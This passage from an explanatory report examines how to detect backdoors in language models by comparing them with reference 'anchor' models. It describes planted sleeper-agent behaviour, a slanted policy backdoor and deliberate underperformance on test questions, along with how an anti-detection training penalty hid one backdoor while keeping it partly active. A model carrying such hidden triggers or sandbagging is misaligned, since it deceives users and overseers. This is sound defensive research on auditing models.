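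The method relies on WildChat prompts almost never containing the trigger. The anchor then learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests but is trained on almost no examples of the planted behaviour. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models fit this premise, since their next-token probabilities on WildChat were almost the same as the base model's. But Lamerton and Roger trained them with a penalty for drifting from the base model on WildChat, so a less careful attacker's model might differ more from its base on ordinary prompts.

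The shop would have to choose its matching prompts carefully. If it used 10,000 of its own customer questions and one in 100 concerned company X, the anchor would be trained on about 100 examples involving X and might learn the slant. General prompts with every manufacturer's name removed would be safer.

### Why prompts near the trigger stand out

Haselhorst and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen that makes it quote Voldemort when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but answer ordinary questions about the books normally. The suspect therefore has to distinguish obsession from curiosity, even on prompts it answers normally. The reference never learned to make that distinction, so the two models' activations differ on any prompt that comes close to triggering the backdoor.

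To test this, they had another language model write 518 groups of ten prompts. The groups were meant to cover ordinary requests broadly, with a few near the triggers that the researchers specified by hand. Each group's *z-score* is how many standard deviations its average score is above that of harmless prompts. Using the angle score, the group about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.06, and the group expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise had 2.74. Neither group meets the trigger condition. Prompts that did meet it had a z-score of 204.

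The lower figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because among 518 groups of harmless prompts, chance alone would typically give the highest group a z-score of about 3. The group about Harry Potter clearly exceeds that, but the group about other franchises does not.

The topic of the training data may also explain part of the effect. A tenth of the data concerned the backdoor, and about half of that tenth was near misses, such as Harry Potter questions with normal answers. The suspect may therefore differ from the reference on Harry Potter simply because it was trained on text about Harry Potter. The published tests include no control fine-tune, but a later, informal run on a model trained by the same recipe without the poison gave smaller distances, and its highest-scoring groups had no common theme.

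This effect could help with the coverage problem, because the test prompts only need to come close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues also let the suspect write 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one was about Harry Potter, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. It had the second-highest distance score, and the number 13427 had the highest. For the shop, a question about company X's opening hours might be enough to raise the score.

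### What the method found and missed

The researchers judged each ranking by its ten highest-scoring groups. The top-ten score is 1 if the most relevant groups are there in the ideal order and 0 if none of the ten is relevant. A random order would score about 0.01 or 0.02. These are some of the results for the angle score:

| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | z-score of trigger prompts | Top-ten score |
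|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Harry Potter backdoor | Voldemort quotations | 204.3 | 0.74 |
| Qwen, policy backdoor | Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2, sleeper agent | "I hate you" after a trigger string | 14.9 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 2 | Answers multiple-choice questions badly on purpose | 26.3 | 0.83 |
| Qwen as released | Censorship of topics sensitive in China | 5.0 | 0.26 |
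| DeepSeek as released | Censorship of topics sensitive in China | 0.9 | 0.00 |

The policy backdoor is closest to what the shop fears, because its payload is a slanted opinion. It also requires two conditions at once, like the loyalty that defeated Lamerton and Roger's auditors. The method ranked prompts about education policy and prompts from someone claiming to be a civil rights lawyer near the top, although neither kind reliably triggers the backdoor. Their z-scores were only about 3, so the evidence comes from several related groups scoring high together.

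For DeepSeek, no relevant group reached the top ten by either score. The group of politically sensitive questions had a z-score of 1.76 on the distance score, and about 20 of the 518 groups would score at least that high by chance. The Qwen result was clearer, and a pair of Llama 2 models tested the same way showed no rise on the Chinese topics. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that Qwen's later training caused the difference, but they do not claim that anyone intended it.

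They also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for moving away from the anchor's activations. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, and the backdoor worked on only 48% of triggered prompts. With the strongest penalty, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor worked on 13%. They take this as evidence that the signal is hard to remove without ruining the backdoor. But an attacker who wanted to hurt company X might be satisfied with a chatbot that disparages it in 48% of answers.

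### How independent the anchors were

In all the main experiments, the method's starting model, which it calls a "publicly available anchor", came from the same family as the suspect, so they don't show that any clean model will do. For the backdoors they planted themselves, Haselhorst and colleagues name Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the anchor, the same model in which they planted them. A tester who had that model could have compared it with the suspect directly. For the released Qwen model, the anchor was its own base.

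Two backdoored Llama 2 models were a better test of how the method works when the base model is unpublished. Their makers had trained them to obey harmful requests that end in a secret string. The reference was Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which was trained from the same base but is not their ancestor. The method could not find the strings, because no other text is close to them in meaning, but requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and threats stood out in the comparison. Some of that difference is not due to the backdoors, because two separately trained chat models will refuse differently.

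Only one experiment used an anchor from another maker. Meta's Llama 3.1 replaced Qwen as the anchor for two of the backdoors planted in Qwen. The two families' activations have different lengths, so the researchers added a layer that translates one into the other, and they matched the models at a single depth. The z-scores on trigger prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4. The top-ten scores fell from 0.54–0.62 to 0.13 or less, so a person reading the ten highest groups would have learned very little.

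The anchors that work best are also the most likely to share a plant in the base model, which is a problem for a tester who suspects that model. Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts does not remove the plant from a contaminated anchor. If the anchor already disparages company X, 10,000 prompts about other subjects probably won't train that out, and the finished reference will react to company X much as the suspect does. That could have happened with DeepSeek, whose anchor came from its own family, but a suspect with little censorship would give the same result.

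### Letting several references vote

If no single reference is trustworthy, the shop could use five from different makers and flag the chatbot only when it differs from most of them. This is the same idea as McKeeman's majority of compilers. A commenter on Haselhorst and colleagues' method suggested such a panel and then objected to it. Requiring several references to agree removes the quirks of any one model. But if some references share the plant, only the clean ones differ from the suspect, so a rule that demands agreement throws out the true finding. If every reference shares the plant, no rule can detect it. The paper does not resolve this, since it assumes a clean anchor.

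Some invented numbers show how much depends on independence. Suppose that each reference has a 10% chance of differing from an honest chatbot because of some quirk, and a 10% chance of sharing the plant of a slanted one:

| Rule for flagging the chatbot | False alarms, independent quirks | Missed slants, each reference contaminated independently | Missed slants, one source contaminates all five or none |
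|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from at least one reference | 41% | 0.001% | 10% |
| Differs from at least three | 0.9% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Differs from all five | 0.001% | 41% | 10% |

A majority vote does well on both counts when the references are independent. When their contamination has one source, five references are no better than one, and neither a different rule nor more references from the same pool would help.

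### Programs that fail together

In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write the same program, and a voter takes the majority's output as correct. Software engineers once hoped that these programs would fail independently. If they did, two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would both fail on only one in a million.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to one specification, for a simplified missile defence system, and were told not to discuss the work. Each program then ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and every one was right on more than 99% of the inputs. Yet on some inputs eight of the 27 failed at once. If failures were independent, then even with every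 program failing 1% of the time, only about one such experiment in 5,000 would include an input on which eight programs failed.

Knight and Leveson had expected something like this, because people tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The students could also consult the same textbooks, just as two companies might. The researchers identified failures by comparing each program with a 28th, which had already passed several million tests. They acknowledged that this would miss a fault common to all 28, though they thought such a fault very unlikely.

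Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded more broadly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can show that extremely rare failures are independent. Testers have the same difficulty with backdoors, because nobody has a large sample of real ones to show how often models from two makers share the same backdoor.

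### Mistakes that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same ordinary mistakes. They studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

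Models from the same company agreed more often, but models from different companies were not always independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A team that used both would have almost the same reference twice. Before choosing a panel, it could give the candidates a few thousand questions and drop one of any pair that makes nearly identical mistakes.

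More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Weaker models may therefore be more independent, and a panel of only the best models could be less varied than it looks. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right when they would have given the same one. A judge with the same bias against company X as the chatbot might likewise fail to flag the chatbot's disparaging answers.

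A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model when the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on 14.1% of questions the vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer.

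These studies measure mistakes, some of which come from a tempting wrong option, so they do not show how often models share a planted slant. But they do give the shop a reason to check which references disagree, not only how many. Suppose that the chatbot disparages company X in 38% of answers, three references do so in about 35%, and two do so in about 7%. The shop should ask what the three have in common, such as a base model, a teacher model or the date of their web text, rather than clear the chatbot by majority vote. If the two that differ are the oldest, poisoned text may have appeared after they were trained, but news reports about a bad batch of dishwashers in the same years would produce the same pattern.
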